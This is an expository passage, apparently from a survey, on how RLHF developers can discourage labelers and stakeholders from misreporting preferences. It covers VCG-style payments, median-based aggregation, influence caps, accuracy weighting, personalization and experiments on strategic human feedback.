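Developers have little freedom to use a different payment. If the other groups' reports are fixed and one group slightly changes its honest report, the payment must change at the same rate as the group's valuation of the model. Otherwise, a small lie in one direction would benefit the group. This determines the payment except for an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Sun and colleagues prove this for weighted sums whenever similar reports lead to similar models, as they do with a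 KL penalty. Group sizes need a separate step because they are whole numbers and can't change slightly. The proof links the sizes through the case of a group that likes every response equally, since such a group has no effect on the model at any size.

A developer who never pays groups therefore can't charge less than the affine maximizer payment. In some cases, the developer can also charge hardly any more without leaving an honest group with a net loss. The payments don't depend on the cost of training, so they may not cover it. A flat fee to cover that cost wouldn't encourage lying, but it could drive some honest groups away.

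The guarantee weakens gradually when the developer measures rewards with error. If the reward model for group $i$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, the group can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. For a group of 40 people with an error of 0.02, that is 1.6 units of reward in total, or 0.04 per member. However, the error bound must hold for every response, and reward models are often least accurate on the unusual responses that training can lead a model to produce.

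### What payments did in the Llama-2 games

Sun and colleagues added these payments to their experiments with Llama-2 7B, in which one group overstated its size or subtracted its rival's reward from its own. In both games and at all three combinations of group sizes, the lying group valued the resulting model more but also paid more, and honesty gave the highest net payoff.

The table gives exact figures for group 1 in the simulations with three groups. Before payment, lying raised the group's valuation in every case.

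| Group sizes | Group 1's lie | Payment | Net payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 1 | Triples its size | 2.09 → 2.50 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Triples its size | 0.62 → 6.51 | 0.43 → −2.51 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Subtracts rivals' rewards, $\gamma = 3$ | 0 → 4.58 | 0.79 → −1.58 |
| 2, 3, 1, with overlapping interests | Triples its size | 0.42 → 1.29 | 0.61 → 0.31 |

Group 1's net payoff in each game equals total welfare minus a constant. With sizes 4, 5 and 3, the constant is 6.51, the welfare the other groups would have had without group 1. When group 1's lie cuts total welfare from 6.94 to 4.00, its net payoff falls by the same 2.94.

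Small lies reduce a group's payoff very little, though. In the simulation with random preferences, a group that shifted 0.01 of its reported reward from its least favorite response to its favorite ended up about 0.0008 worse off after payment. A shift of 0.1 left it 0.0056 worse off. Groups therefore have good reason to avoid large lies but little reason to report their rewards precisely.

These experiments are a weak test of whether payments would work in practice. The developer picks the best model from a fixed set of hybrids, and the theorem already guarantees that honesty is optimal under that condition. The results show how large the payments can be, but not how a hospital or a sales department would respond to a bill.

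### The cost of computing a payment

To bill group $i$, the developer has to know what model it would have trained without that group. With five hospitals, the developer would therefore need six training runs, one for the model they use and five to work out the bills. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

One method uses the intermediate versions of the model that developers normally save during the main training run. For each group, the developer finds the saved version that best serves everyone else and treats it as the model trained without that group. This requires no extra training, and no payment can be negative, because the final model is among the versions considered. But the saved versions depend on the group's own report, so reporting honestly is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Sun and colleagues argue that this dependence is too complicated for groups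 to exploit in practice, which seems plausible but is untested.

The other shortcut is to train a separate model for each group, without that group's report, but stop early. This preserves the incentive to be honest, since a group can't influence training that ignores its report. However, the final model may serve the other groups better than the half-trained one. The group's payment would then be negative, meaning the developer would owe it money.

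Both shortcuts approximate only the comparison model. The main run must still find the best policy for the reported rewards. If it stops before reaching that policy, a group could gain by exaggerating its rewards to push the model the rest of the way.

### Opinions, comparisons and advertisements

Park and colleagues avoid the extra training runs by charging for opinions about individual questions. Each labeler states a probability for every candidate answer, and the developer combines these into one distribution for training. A labeler's loss is the distance between their real opinion and the combined distribution. In their example, one labeler assigns 60% to the first of two answers and everyone else assigns it 20%. The developer takes the lowest probability anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the first answer 33%. If the first labeler instead claims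 about 87%, the combined figure rises to 60%, which matches their real opinion, no matter how many other labelers there are.

Their mechanism chooses the distribution with the smallest total distance from everyone's opinions and charges each labeler for the distance they add for the others. Suppose two labelers assign the first answer 60% and 20%, and the developer combines their opinions with a geometric average, which minimizes total KL divergence. If both report honestly, the result is 38%. The first labeler's distance from this result is 0.098 and their charge is 0.086, for a total loss of 0.18. By claiming 90%, they could move the result to 60% and reduce their distance to zero, but their charge, and so their total loss, would be 0.38.

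The developer can compute these charges quickly because each involves only a short list of answers. But the method assumes labelers care about the combined opinion on each question. A labeler who cares about the finished model might still misreport on one question to influence the model's answers to others.

Most labelers give comparisons, not probabilities. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) estimates each person's costs from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, then computes VCG payments from the estimates. With $K$ well-chosen questions per person and costs that depend on $d$ known features, the most anyone can gain by lying is of order $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves the bound.

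They tested this in a simulated electricity market, where households receive payments for adjusting their heating and cooling. After 1,000 questions, a household that misreported its costs gained at most 0.03 under VCG, compared with 0.22 when the operator simply paid each household the cost it had reported. The proof requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ questions per person, where $d$ is the number of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 15 text features, which would require more than 120 questions, but some of their annotators had answered only 20. Language models would probably need many more features, so the method looks better suited to a few organizations than to a large public.

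*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes an auction for influence over a single chatbot reply. For example, when a user asks how to learn an instrument online, a music school and an instrument shop both want to be mentioned. The objective is the usual weighted sum of rewards with a KL penalty, where the advertisers are the stakeholders and the ordinary chatbot is the reference model.

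Fine-tuning a model for every question would be far too expensive. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, instead generates a list of candidate replies, gets each advertiser's reward for each one, and picks a reply at random, favoring those with high total reward and high probability under the reference model. These probabilities are exactly optimal for the candidates on the list, so a suitable payment makes honesty optimal however short the list is. If $\pi_{-i}$ gives the probabilities the candidates would have had without advertiser $i$'s report, an honest advertiser's expected net payoff is

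$$\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{-i}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_i(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

When training is exact and includes a KL penalty, Sun and colleagues' payment leaves a group with the same amount, once $r_i$ is multiplied by the group's size.

In 1,250 simulated auctions with Llama-2 7B, 20 candidate replies nearly matched the estimated quality of the exact optimum, provided that the model writing them had a short description of each advertiser. This took about as much computation as five ordinary queries. Advertisers were better off on average, but MOSAIC can't guarantee this in every case, because a reply can harm an advertiser whether or not it takes part. The rewards came from models that Soumalias and colleagues had instructed to advertise, so the experiment doesn't show what real companies would pay. The user doesn't report anything, and only the KL penalty protects their interests.

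### Objections to payments

VCG payments assume that the developer knows what a unit of reward is worth in money. Suppose labeler 1 in the first example values a unit of reward at \$3, but the developer charges only \$1 per unit. Lying then brings labeler 1 a benefit worth 75 cents and costs 50 cents, for a net gain of 25 cents. The developer can't infer the right price from comparisons between responses, because they don't separate how strongly a person prefers a response from how consistently that person answers. Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows how consistent each person is. A developer could include money in the comparisons, for example by asking a hospital whether it would accept its second-choice model for a \$10,000 discount. The discount at which the hospital is indifferent is the dollar value it places on getting its first choice rather than its second, however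 noisy its answers are.

If stakeholders report in dollars, however, those with more money have more influence. Suppose a large hospital would pay \$30,000 for its preferred model and a small clinic would pay \$10,000 for another. The hospital wins, even if the choice matters more to the clinic's patients. The developer can correct for this by giving the clinic's dollars a weight of 4. The clinic then wins and pays \$7,500, which is the hospital's \$30,000 loss divided by 4, and reporting honestly is still optimal. But the developer has to set the weights without using the reports, which means deciding in advance whose needs count for more.

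Returning the payments to labelers can give them a reason to exaggerate their losses. In the two-labeler example, labeler 2 pays a quarter, which equals the loss reported by labeler 1, who would have preferred $b$. If labeler 1 received that payment, they could claim a loss of 0.49 and nearly double their compensation without changing the choice. Landolt and colleagues list this lack of budget balance among VCG's known limitations, along with the risk of lost revenue.

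Some social objectives don't work with payments at all. Sun and colleagues note that their payment formula doesn't fit the max-min rule or the Nash product, because it requires a sum from which the developer can separate one group's reward. In the medical example, no other payment rule can keep group 2 honest under max-min either. Group 2's average reward is 0.55 when it reports its original numbers. If it reports rewards three times as large, the model changes and its average falls to 0.26 on the original scale. A payment rule would have to make honest reporting the best choice both for a group with the original rewards and for one that really cares three times as much. For the first group, the payment for the original report can exceed the payment for the tripled one by at most 0.28. For the second, it must exceed it by at least 0.85.

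The Nash product has a similar problem because it ignores the scale of each group's rewards. Requiring everyone's rewards to have the same maximum would rule out the tripled report but would also prevent groups from showing how much is at stake. Sun and colleagues give a general test, cycle monotonicity, for whether a rule can work with payments, but they describe it as complex to check.

Payments also fail to stop collusion. Suppose two companies would each gain 1 from a change that costs everyone else a total of 10. If both claim to gain 11, the developer makes the change and charges neither of them, because either claim would have been enough without the other. If one company reports honestly instead, the other has to pay 9, so each has to trust the other.

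One person with several accounts doesn't have that problem. Suppose labeler 1 opens two extra accounts and reports honestly from all three. Response $b$ now wins by 2.25 to 2. If any one of these accounts were removed, $a$ and $b$ would tie, so none of the three owes anything, and labeler 1 still gets their favorite response. A developer can prevent this by verifying participants' identities, which is easy when the participants are hospitals and difficult when they are anonymous users.

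Most RLHF systems don't charge people for feedback, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a government could do so through taxes, or that AI companies could use personalized negative payments. Volunteers would probably stop giving feedback if they were charged for it. A developer could pay everyone a fixed fee larger than the likely charge, which wouldn't affect honesty. But when millions of people take part, each person barely changes the model, so both the charge and the gain from lying alone are tiny. Payments would then add a lot of administration to solve a small problem, and organized groups could still avoid them.

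### Where payments fit

Payments work best when a few identifiable organizations share a model and have their own budgets. Hospitals are a good example because they already have to divide the cost of training, they can estimate what a better model is worth to them, and the developer can check their size. Advertisers also fit well, since they are used to bidding for attention. Departments of one company are a less clear case, because a manager may not treat the department's budget like their own money.

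Hired labelers with no stake in the model have no reason to pay for influence over it, so they need a different kind of payment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes peer prediction from VCG-style methods, which are for participants who can benefit from manipulating the training rule.

Payments are least suitable for deciding a public chatbot's rules on contested or dangerous topics. The people who can't afford to pay may have the most at stake, and many people would object to selling influence over such rules even if everyone bid honestly.

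## Limiting influence without payments

A developer who can't charge for influence can limit how far any one report moves the result. The oldest way is to replace the average with the median, the middle report when all the reports are sorted.

### Why the median resists exaggeration

Suppose a model has one setting for caution, and three people want it at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If all three report honestly, the mean is 0.53. The third person can move the mean to 0.9 by reporting 2.0. The median stays at 0.5, because it depends only on how many reports lie on each side of it. The third person could move the median by reporting less than 0.5, but that would take it further from 0.9.

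Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) is the classic study of such rules. The median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that everyone prefers options nearer to their own ideal point. This case is an exception to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Unlike VCG payments, the median also resists collusion, because no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. If a group's lies raise the median, at least one member must have switched from a report at or below the old median to one above it. If that member's honest report was their ideal point, the higher median is further from what they wanted. However, a person can still manipulate the median with fake accounts. If the third person opens two extra accounts and reports 0.9 from all three, the median becomes 0.9.

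### From one number to a whole reward function

A reward function has many parameters, so Kleine Buening and colleagues take a separate median for each one. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as brevity and caution. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to that labeler's $n$ comparisons. The result is called a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).
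2. Put a confidence set around each estimate. It contains all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the labeler's answers, and it shrinks as the labeler answers more questions.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median of each coordinate, meaning the weight on each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks to get a set of possible medians, $\mathcal{C}$.
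4. Score each policy by its worst case over these medians, $\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}} \theta\cdot z(\pi)$, where $z(\pi)$ lists the average amount of each feature in the policy's responses.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The table shows an example with three labelers. For simplicity, each confidence set is the estimate plus or minus 0.3.

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on caution |
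| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler 1 | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) |
| Labeler 2 | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) |
| Labeler 3 | −0.6 (−0.9 to −0.3) | −0.8 (−1.1 to −0.5) |
| Possible medians | 0.1 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.2 |

Suppose the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The median weight on brevity is positive throughout its range, so the method makes responses as brief as possible. If labeler 1 claimed a weight of 15 on brevity, nothing would change. The median weight on caution could be positive or negative, so moving caution away from zero in either direction would lower the worst-case reward, and the method leaves it at zero.

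### The box assumption

This example treats brevity and caution as separate decisions. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that features can always be set separately. Under this assumption, the combinations of average features that policies can achieve form a box, so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range, whatever the values of the others.

In a box, the best policy uses as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each weight matters. With an odd number of labelers, the median is positive exactly when most labelers' weights are positive, so each coordinate becomes a majority vote on whether to have more or less of that feature. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change its sign, and reversing the sign means voting against one's own preference.

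If the features don't form a box, labelers can manipulate the medians. Take the earlier pair of responses, $a$ with features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b$ with $(\tfrac34,0)$, where more caution means less brevity. Three labelers have weights $(1, 0.4)$, $(0.6, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0)$. The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so $a$ wins by 0.5 to 0.45. Labeler 1 slightly prefers $b$, valuing it at 0.75 and $a$ at 0.7. If labeler 1 reports a weight of zero on caution, the second median falls to zero and $b$ wins.

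The assumption is reasonable for features such as tone and length, which a model can usually vary independently, but much less so for brevity and thoroughness, or for helpfulness and harmlessness when a user asks for dangerous information.

The result also leaves out the KL penalty, which makes the policy depend on the size of the median as well as its sign. Suppose the reference model produces a cautious and a bold response equally often, $\beta$ is 1, and three labelers put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on caution. With honest reports, the tuned model produces the cautious response 62% of the time. If the middle labeler reports 0.9, this rises to 71%, which that labeler prefers. Moulin's result doesn't prevent this, because a reward weight of 0.5 isn't an ideal point. Anyone with a positive weight on caution wants the cautious response as often as possible.

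### What the method guarantees

If labelers could report their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof under the box assumption. Because it estimates the weights from noisy comparisons, it is only approximately so. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$'s gain from lying is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers and $n$ the number of comparisons per labeler. Asking four times as many questions roughly halves the bound. The coverage factor $\kappa_i$ is large if some policy could deliver a mix of features that labeler $i$'s comparisons barely tested. Guarantees about a policy's quality usually require good data only on the best policy. Here the data must cover every policy, since a lie could lead to any of them. Labelers can't affect $\kappa_i$, because the developer chooses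 the comparisons.

The constant $C$ can be large because it grows exponentially with the largest reward the method allows. If rewards can reach 3, it includes a factor of about 22. It grows this way because a labeler who almost always chooses the same response reveals little about how much better that response is.

Labelers still have an incentive to exaggerate their real preferences, but not to lie in other ways. In the table, labeler 2 would like slightly less caution, but the method can't detect this. By answering as if their weight were −1, labeler 2 makes all the possible medians negative, and the model becomes as bold as it can. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their welfare guarantee still holds when labelers exaggerate this way.

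That guarantee limits how far the average reward falls below the best achievable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labelers' comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks with more labelers. The second is the cost of estimation error, and it shrinks with more comparisons but grows with more labelers. Going from 10 labelers to 40 halves the first term, ignoring logarithms. To keep the second from growing, each labeler must then answer 16 times as many questions, for 64 times as many in total.

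The first term also depends on how preferences vary across people. The proof assumes that labelers' weights are random draws from a distribution with few extreme values, and that the median of many draws is close to their average. This is true of symmetric distributions but can fail for lopsided ones. If 60% of people put a weight of 1 on a feature and 40% put −2 on it, the average is −0.2, but the median of a large sample is almost certainly 1. Adding labelers doesn't close this gap. In the earlier college-admissions example, using the median would lead to answers that leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of students mildly prefer them.

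The general bound of $1/k$ on strategyproof methods still applies to the method. In the worst case for that bound, every response has its own feature. A policy can't give every response a high probability at once, so the features don't form a box.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the guarantees to multi-step tasks but don't test the method on a large language model. They leave non-linear rewards, restricted sets of policies and alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model to future work. These gaps matter in practice because a real reward model computes its score with a neural network that may use thousands of internal features. With $d$ in the thousands, the guarantee would mean little unless each labeler answered many thousands of questions. The method seems closest to usable with a few dozen labelers and a short list of features that people can name.

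### Capping a group's influence

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, set a looser goal called population-bounded manipulability, which limits how much influence a group can gain by lying but doesn't require that lying never helps the group.

A group here is everyone with the same favorite response. Let $w_k$ be group $k$'s share of the population, and let $\pi'(y_k)$ be the probability of its favorite, $y_k$, after the group has submitted whatever false rankings it likes. The axiom requires that

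$$\pi'(y_k) \;\le\; \gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2 = 1.$$

A group can therefore guarantee that its favorite is chosen only if it is the whole population. The strictest version has $\gamma_2 = 0$, so a group with 30% of the people can get its favorite chosen at most 30% of the time. Random dictatorship meets this standard. The Borda count fails even the weakest version, and Kim and colleagues give an example in which a group with 45% of the people guarantees its favorite by lying.

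Random dictatorship requires knowing everyone's first choice, which anonymous comparisons don't always reveal. Suppose a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over A over C, and a third rank C over A over B. A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each with two-thirds of the vote. The results would be the same if two-thirds ranked A over B over C and the rest ranked C over B over A, but then B would be nobody's first choice.

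Kim and colleagues instead work out the largest share that each group could have. Everyone whose favorite is $y_i$ chooses it in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than $u_i$, the response's worst win rate against any other response. Their method produces responses in proportion to these limits:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the example with three equal groups, the worst win rates are two-thirds for A and one-third each for B and C. The model therefore produces A half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

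The proof that this satisfies the axiom is short. A lying group would like to lower the other responses' worst win rates. It can't push any of them below the share of people who really rank that response first, because those people still choose it every time. The other limits therefore add up to at least $1-w_k$, which gives

$$\pi'(y_k) \;\le\; \frac{u_k}{u_k+1-w_k} \;\le\; \frac{1+w_k}{2}.$$

The bound on the right is loose, since it would allow a group with 10% of the people to get its favorite 55% of the time. The middle expression is often much stricter. If that group's favorite has a worst win rate of 20%, the limit is 18%.

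A group can still make its favorite more likely by lying. In the example with three equal groups, B's supporters can falsely rank C above A, which lowers A's worst win rate to one-third and raises B's probability from 25% to 33%. Kim and colleagues count this as a gain because they measure a group's success only by how often the model produces its favorite. But the lie also makes A less common and C more common, so B's supporters end up worse off if C is worth nothing to them and A is worth more than half as much as B.

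In the earlier 60/40 example, the lie that worked under the Borda count hurts the majority. With honest reports, the model produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the majority falsely ranks C above B, A's probability drops to 43% because the model now sometimes produces C.

Paraphrases are a more serious problem for a language model. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer includes two versions of A that people like equally. Each version's worst win rate is 50%, against the other version, while B's is 40%. A's total probability rises from 60% to 71%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. To prevent this, a developer would need to group similar responses before applying the rule.

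Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They added a parameter that strengthens the policy's preference for responses with high worst win rates. When this parameter was 1, a single group gained an average of 0.0009 in probability by manipulating, compared with 0.061 under RLHF and 0.012 under NLHF. But a more proportional policy wins fewer comparisons. The fully proportional version beat a randomly chosen movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The limits on group size were also fairly loose. They averaged 0.19, while the average share of 20 groups is 0.05.

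They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, but measured only its win rate and how proportionally it represented the groups. The evidence on manipulation therefore comes from movie rankings.

### Weighting labelers by accuracy

A developer who collects feedback repeatedly can reduce the influence of labelers whose earlier answers turned out to be wrong. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a rule for doing this. In each round, labelers report the probability that one response is better than another, and the developer trains on the weighted average of their reports. The developer then observes which response customers prefer and updates each labeler's weight:

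$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,e_i\big),$$

where $e_i$ is labeler $i$'s average squared error in that round and $\alpha$ controls how fast the weights change. With five labelers and 100 rounds, their formula sets $\alpha$ to about 0.12. A labeler whose average error is 0.10 then ends up with about six times the weight of one whose average error is 0.25.

Squared error encourages labelers to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose a labeler thinks customers have a 70% chance of preferring the first response. Reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30. Hao and Duan also prove that the rule's total error over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most order $\sqrt T$. The average excess per round therefore shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows, which isn't generally true when all labelers have equal weight.

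This guarantee applies to labelers who want as much weight as possible over the whole process. A labeler who cares about the model itself could answer honestly to build up weight, then use it to answer dishonestly on a question that matters to them. In the last round, they would have no future weight to lose by doing so.

The goal also explains why Hao and Duan find that the median isn't truthful. In their model, each labeler wants the developer to select their report, so they try to guess where the median will be. Moulin's labelers instead want the result to be close to their ideal point, whoever reported it.

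The rule also needs a standard of accuracy. If 60% of customers prefer blunt answers to cautious ones, a labeler who reports their own firm preference for caution has an expected error of 0.60. Reporting 60% for the blunt answer instead would reduce it to 0.24. The rule therefore rewards people for predicting what customers want and penalizes those who honestly report a minority preference. Like weighting people by consistency, it is better suited to labelers applying a shared standard than to stakeholders with different preferences.

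A follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, restricts the method to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road was congested at a certain time. In California, nearly 40,000 road sensors can answer such questions after a delay. The paper acknowledges that ordinary crowdsourcing has no equivalent. It also extends the method to cases where only one worker answers per round, with the same $\sqrt T$ guarantee.

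Hao and Duan randomly generated both the labelers' preferences and the correct answers in their simulations, so the results provide little evidence of how real labelers would behave.

### Separate models for separate people

All these methods manage a conflict over one shared policy. A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving each stakeholder a separate policy $\pi_i$, trained only on that stakeholder's report. The social objective then becomes $\sum_i w_i \hat U_i(\pi_i)$, which splits into a separate problem for each stakeholder. In the medical example, the first group gets the blunt response and the second gets the cautious one. Each group receives a reward of 1, so neither can gain by misreporting its preferences.

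The developer doesn't need to train a complete model for each person, because one model can take a description of the user as an input, as in the method Brodkey and colleagues propose. A bigger difficulty is that most people provide very few comparisons. If the developer fills the gaps with data from similar users, one person's lies can make other people's models worse. But the liar has no reason to do this unless they care about those other models.

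Personalization also leaves the incentive problems that need only one party, such as exaggerating to weaken the KL penalty.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that separate policies can also help when the companies behind the models have their own agendas. In its setup, companies commit to how their chatbots will behave, and each user then picks a chatbot and uses its advice to make a decision. Users don't report their preferences, so they can't misreport them, but a company that uses the same policy for everyone has to trade off one user's decision against another's.

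Their main example shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose two companies each know which of 200 options is right. A user gets 1 for choosing the right option, 0.01 for giving up, and 0.005 on average for guessing at random. Company 1 gets ¼ if user 1 chooses correctly and ¾ if user 2 gives up. Company 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If each company must treat both users alike, neither can do better than revealing nothing, so both users give up. With a separate policy for each user, company 1 can inform only user 1 and company 2 can inform only user 2, so both users learn the answer.

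More generally, Collina and colleagues prove that personalization gives each user nearly what they would get from a perfectly aligned chatbot that had only the information the companies share. This requires each user's interests to be close to a positive mixture of what different companies want that user to do. In a test using survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies, such mixtures fitted the opinions of most, but not all, groups well. The guarantee also holds when a new user with unusual preferences arrives, whereas under a single policy for everyone, a new user can ruin the outcome for the others.

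These results assume that each user's payoff depends only on that user's own decision. When one person's outputs affect other people, stakeholder $i$'s reward becomes $U_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, and the objective can no longer be optimized separately for each user. Suppose one user would gain 1 from a model that writes convincing fake reviews, while each of 99 other people would lose 0.05. Their total loss of 4.95 exceeds the user's gain, so the developer should refuse. But to learn this, the developer has to ask the others about a model they don't use, and each side again has a reason to exaggerate. The same applies to scams and instructions for making weapons.

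Outputs can also affect other people through training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns mostly from its own earlier outputs. In each round, the model's owner selects which outputs to train on, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. If the owner and the public have some favorites in common, only those survive in the long run. If they have none in common, the owner's favorites that the public likes best survive. The analysis assumes fixed preferences and perfect training, so the exact outcomes are idealized. But it shows how separate models could influence one another if developers train each on the others' text.

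In other cases, people need a common rule. A hospital can't have each doctor's assistant use a different standard to rank the same patients for surgery. Groups may also share a model because none can afford its own, like the hospitals Sun and colleagues describe.

Even a highly personalized chatbot needs common limits on what users can choose. For example, a developer might let users decide how graphic the violence in their fiction should be, up to some maximum. If each person has an ideal maximum and likes other limits less the further they are from it, the developer can ask everyone for their ideal and use the median, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Users who want milder fiction can still choose a lower setting.

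## Whether people do report strategically

These defenses are unnecessary if people answer honestly anyway, which is mostly the case in ordinary contract labeling. Most labelers are contractors who follow written guidelines. They don't know how the developer will combine their answers, and they gain nothing from the finished model, so they seem to have no reason to distort it.

Whether people report strategically is hard to judge, partly because false or unreliable answers have different causes. People who report strategically misstate their preferences to get a model that suits them, like the cautious minority in the medical example that overrated the compromise. A saboteur wants the model to mislead or harm others, for example by repeating a false rumor about a company. A tired or undecided labeler gives unreliable answers without trying to change the model. A strategyproof rule helps only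 with strategic reports. Saboteurs can honestly report that they want the model to spread the rumor, and a rule that gives everyone some influence will give them some too.

### Who has a reason and a chance

To report strategically, a person needs a stake in how the model turns out, access to the training signal, some idea of how the developer uses the answers, and enough influence to change the result. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each condition holds for four groups.

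| | Stake in the outcome | Access to the training signal | Idea of the rule | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors | Usually none | Yes | Know the guidelines only | Moderate |
| Users who rate replies | Some | If the developer trains on ratings | Vague | Tiny, except on rare topics |
| Participants in public consultations | Yes, on issues they care about | Indirect | Depends on what the developer publishes | Small, unless they organize |
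| Organizations sharing a model | Large | Yes | Usually good | Large |

Individual contractors can have a surprisingly large effect on the tuned model. InstructGPT had about 40 labelers, so each provided a fortieth of the comparisons on average. Suppose 39 labelers are evenly split between two responses, A and B, that the reference model produces equally often. If the fortieth always chooses A, the pooled reward is 0.05 higher for A than for B, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned model produces A 62% of the time. That falls to 38% if the fortieth labeler always chooses B.

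Ordinary users, by contrast, care how the chatbot behaves because they use it, but among a million raters one person's choice on the same pair would make no noticeable difference. Their ratings do sometimes reach training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Hypnosis* that providers periodically update their models with users' feedback, and cite OpenAI as an example. Chats can also become training data. According to the market research company eMarketer, Anthropic trains on them unless users opt out. But a chat is a much less direct way than a rating to say which answer was better.

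Public consultations ask people what rules a model should follow. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a research model on the result. At that size, an organized group of 50 would have about 5% of the votes. A developer can make it harder for such a group to join by inviting a random sample instead of accepting volunteers.

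Participants in a consultation will also want to know how the developer used their answers. Publishing the rule gives strategic participants the information they need to manipulate it, but keeping it secret makes the consultation harder to trust. The developer can fully explain a strategyproof rule without giving anyone a reason to lie, which is an advantage even if everyone is currently honest.

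All four conditions are most likely to hold for organizations that share a model. A hospital that helps pay for training has a lot at stake, probably knows the terms, and may be one of only five participants. Whether a real hospital would lie is unknown, because the groups in the Llama-2 games described earlier were simulated.

### What people do when an algorithm learns from them

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether people change their behavior to influence a recommendation algorithm. The researchers recruited 750 people to use a music player and analyzed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random for everyone, but the researchers told participants different things about the algorithm. Half expected personalized recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's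 taste. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

Participants who thought likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more than those who didn't. Participants probably weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because the instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet people who read them gave fewer likes and dislikes than people with no information.

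However, self-interest doesn't fully explain the results. If people were only trying to improve their own recommendations, information about the algorithm should have affected people who expected recommendations more than those who didn't. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did.

In a survey afterward, some participants described outright misreports. One hated a song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. About 47% of participants appeared to do something similar on real platforms, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. These listeners were also shaping only their own recommendations, with no loss to anyone else, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether people would lie to outvote someone else.

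Another series of experiments is closer to labeling, because participants could influence how an AI treats other people. The experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split \$10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer therefore costs the second player money, but it might teach an AI to make fairer offers.

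*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments. In the first, 110 people who believed that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session rejected more offers of \$1 to \$3 than a control group of 103. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group who believed that only other people would meet the AI. This group rejected more low offers than the control group, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and about as many as the people who expected to meet the AI themselves.

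This weakens the objection about contractors. The participants were paid online workers, and some changed their answers to influence the AI even though they had nothing to gain from how it would behave. A labeler with no personal stake may similarly want a model to be fairer, or to take a certain side on a moral or political question.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, though. An offer of \$3 was worth 15 cents if the researchers drew that round for payment, or less than a cent on average over 24 rounds. By contrast, a contractor who ignores the guidelines could lose the job. People in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, so feeling watched may explain some of the difference.

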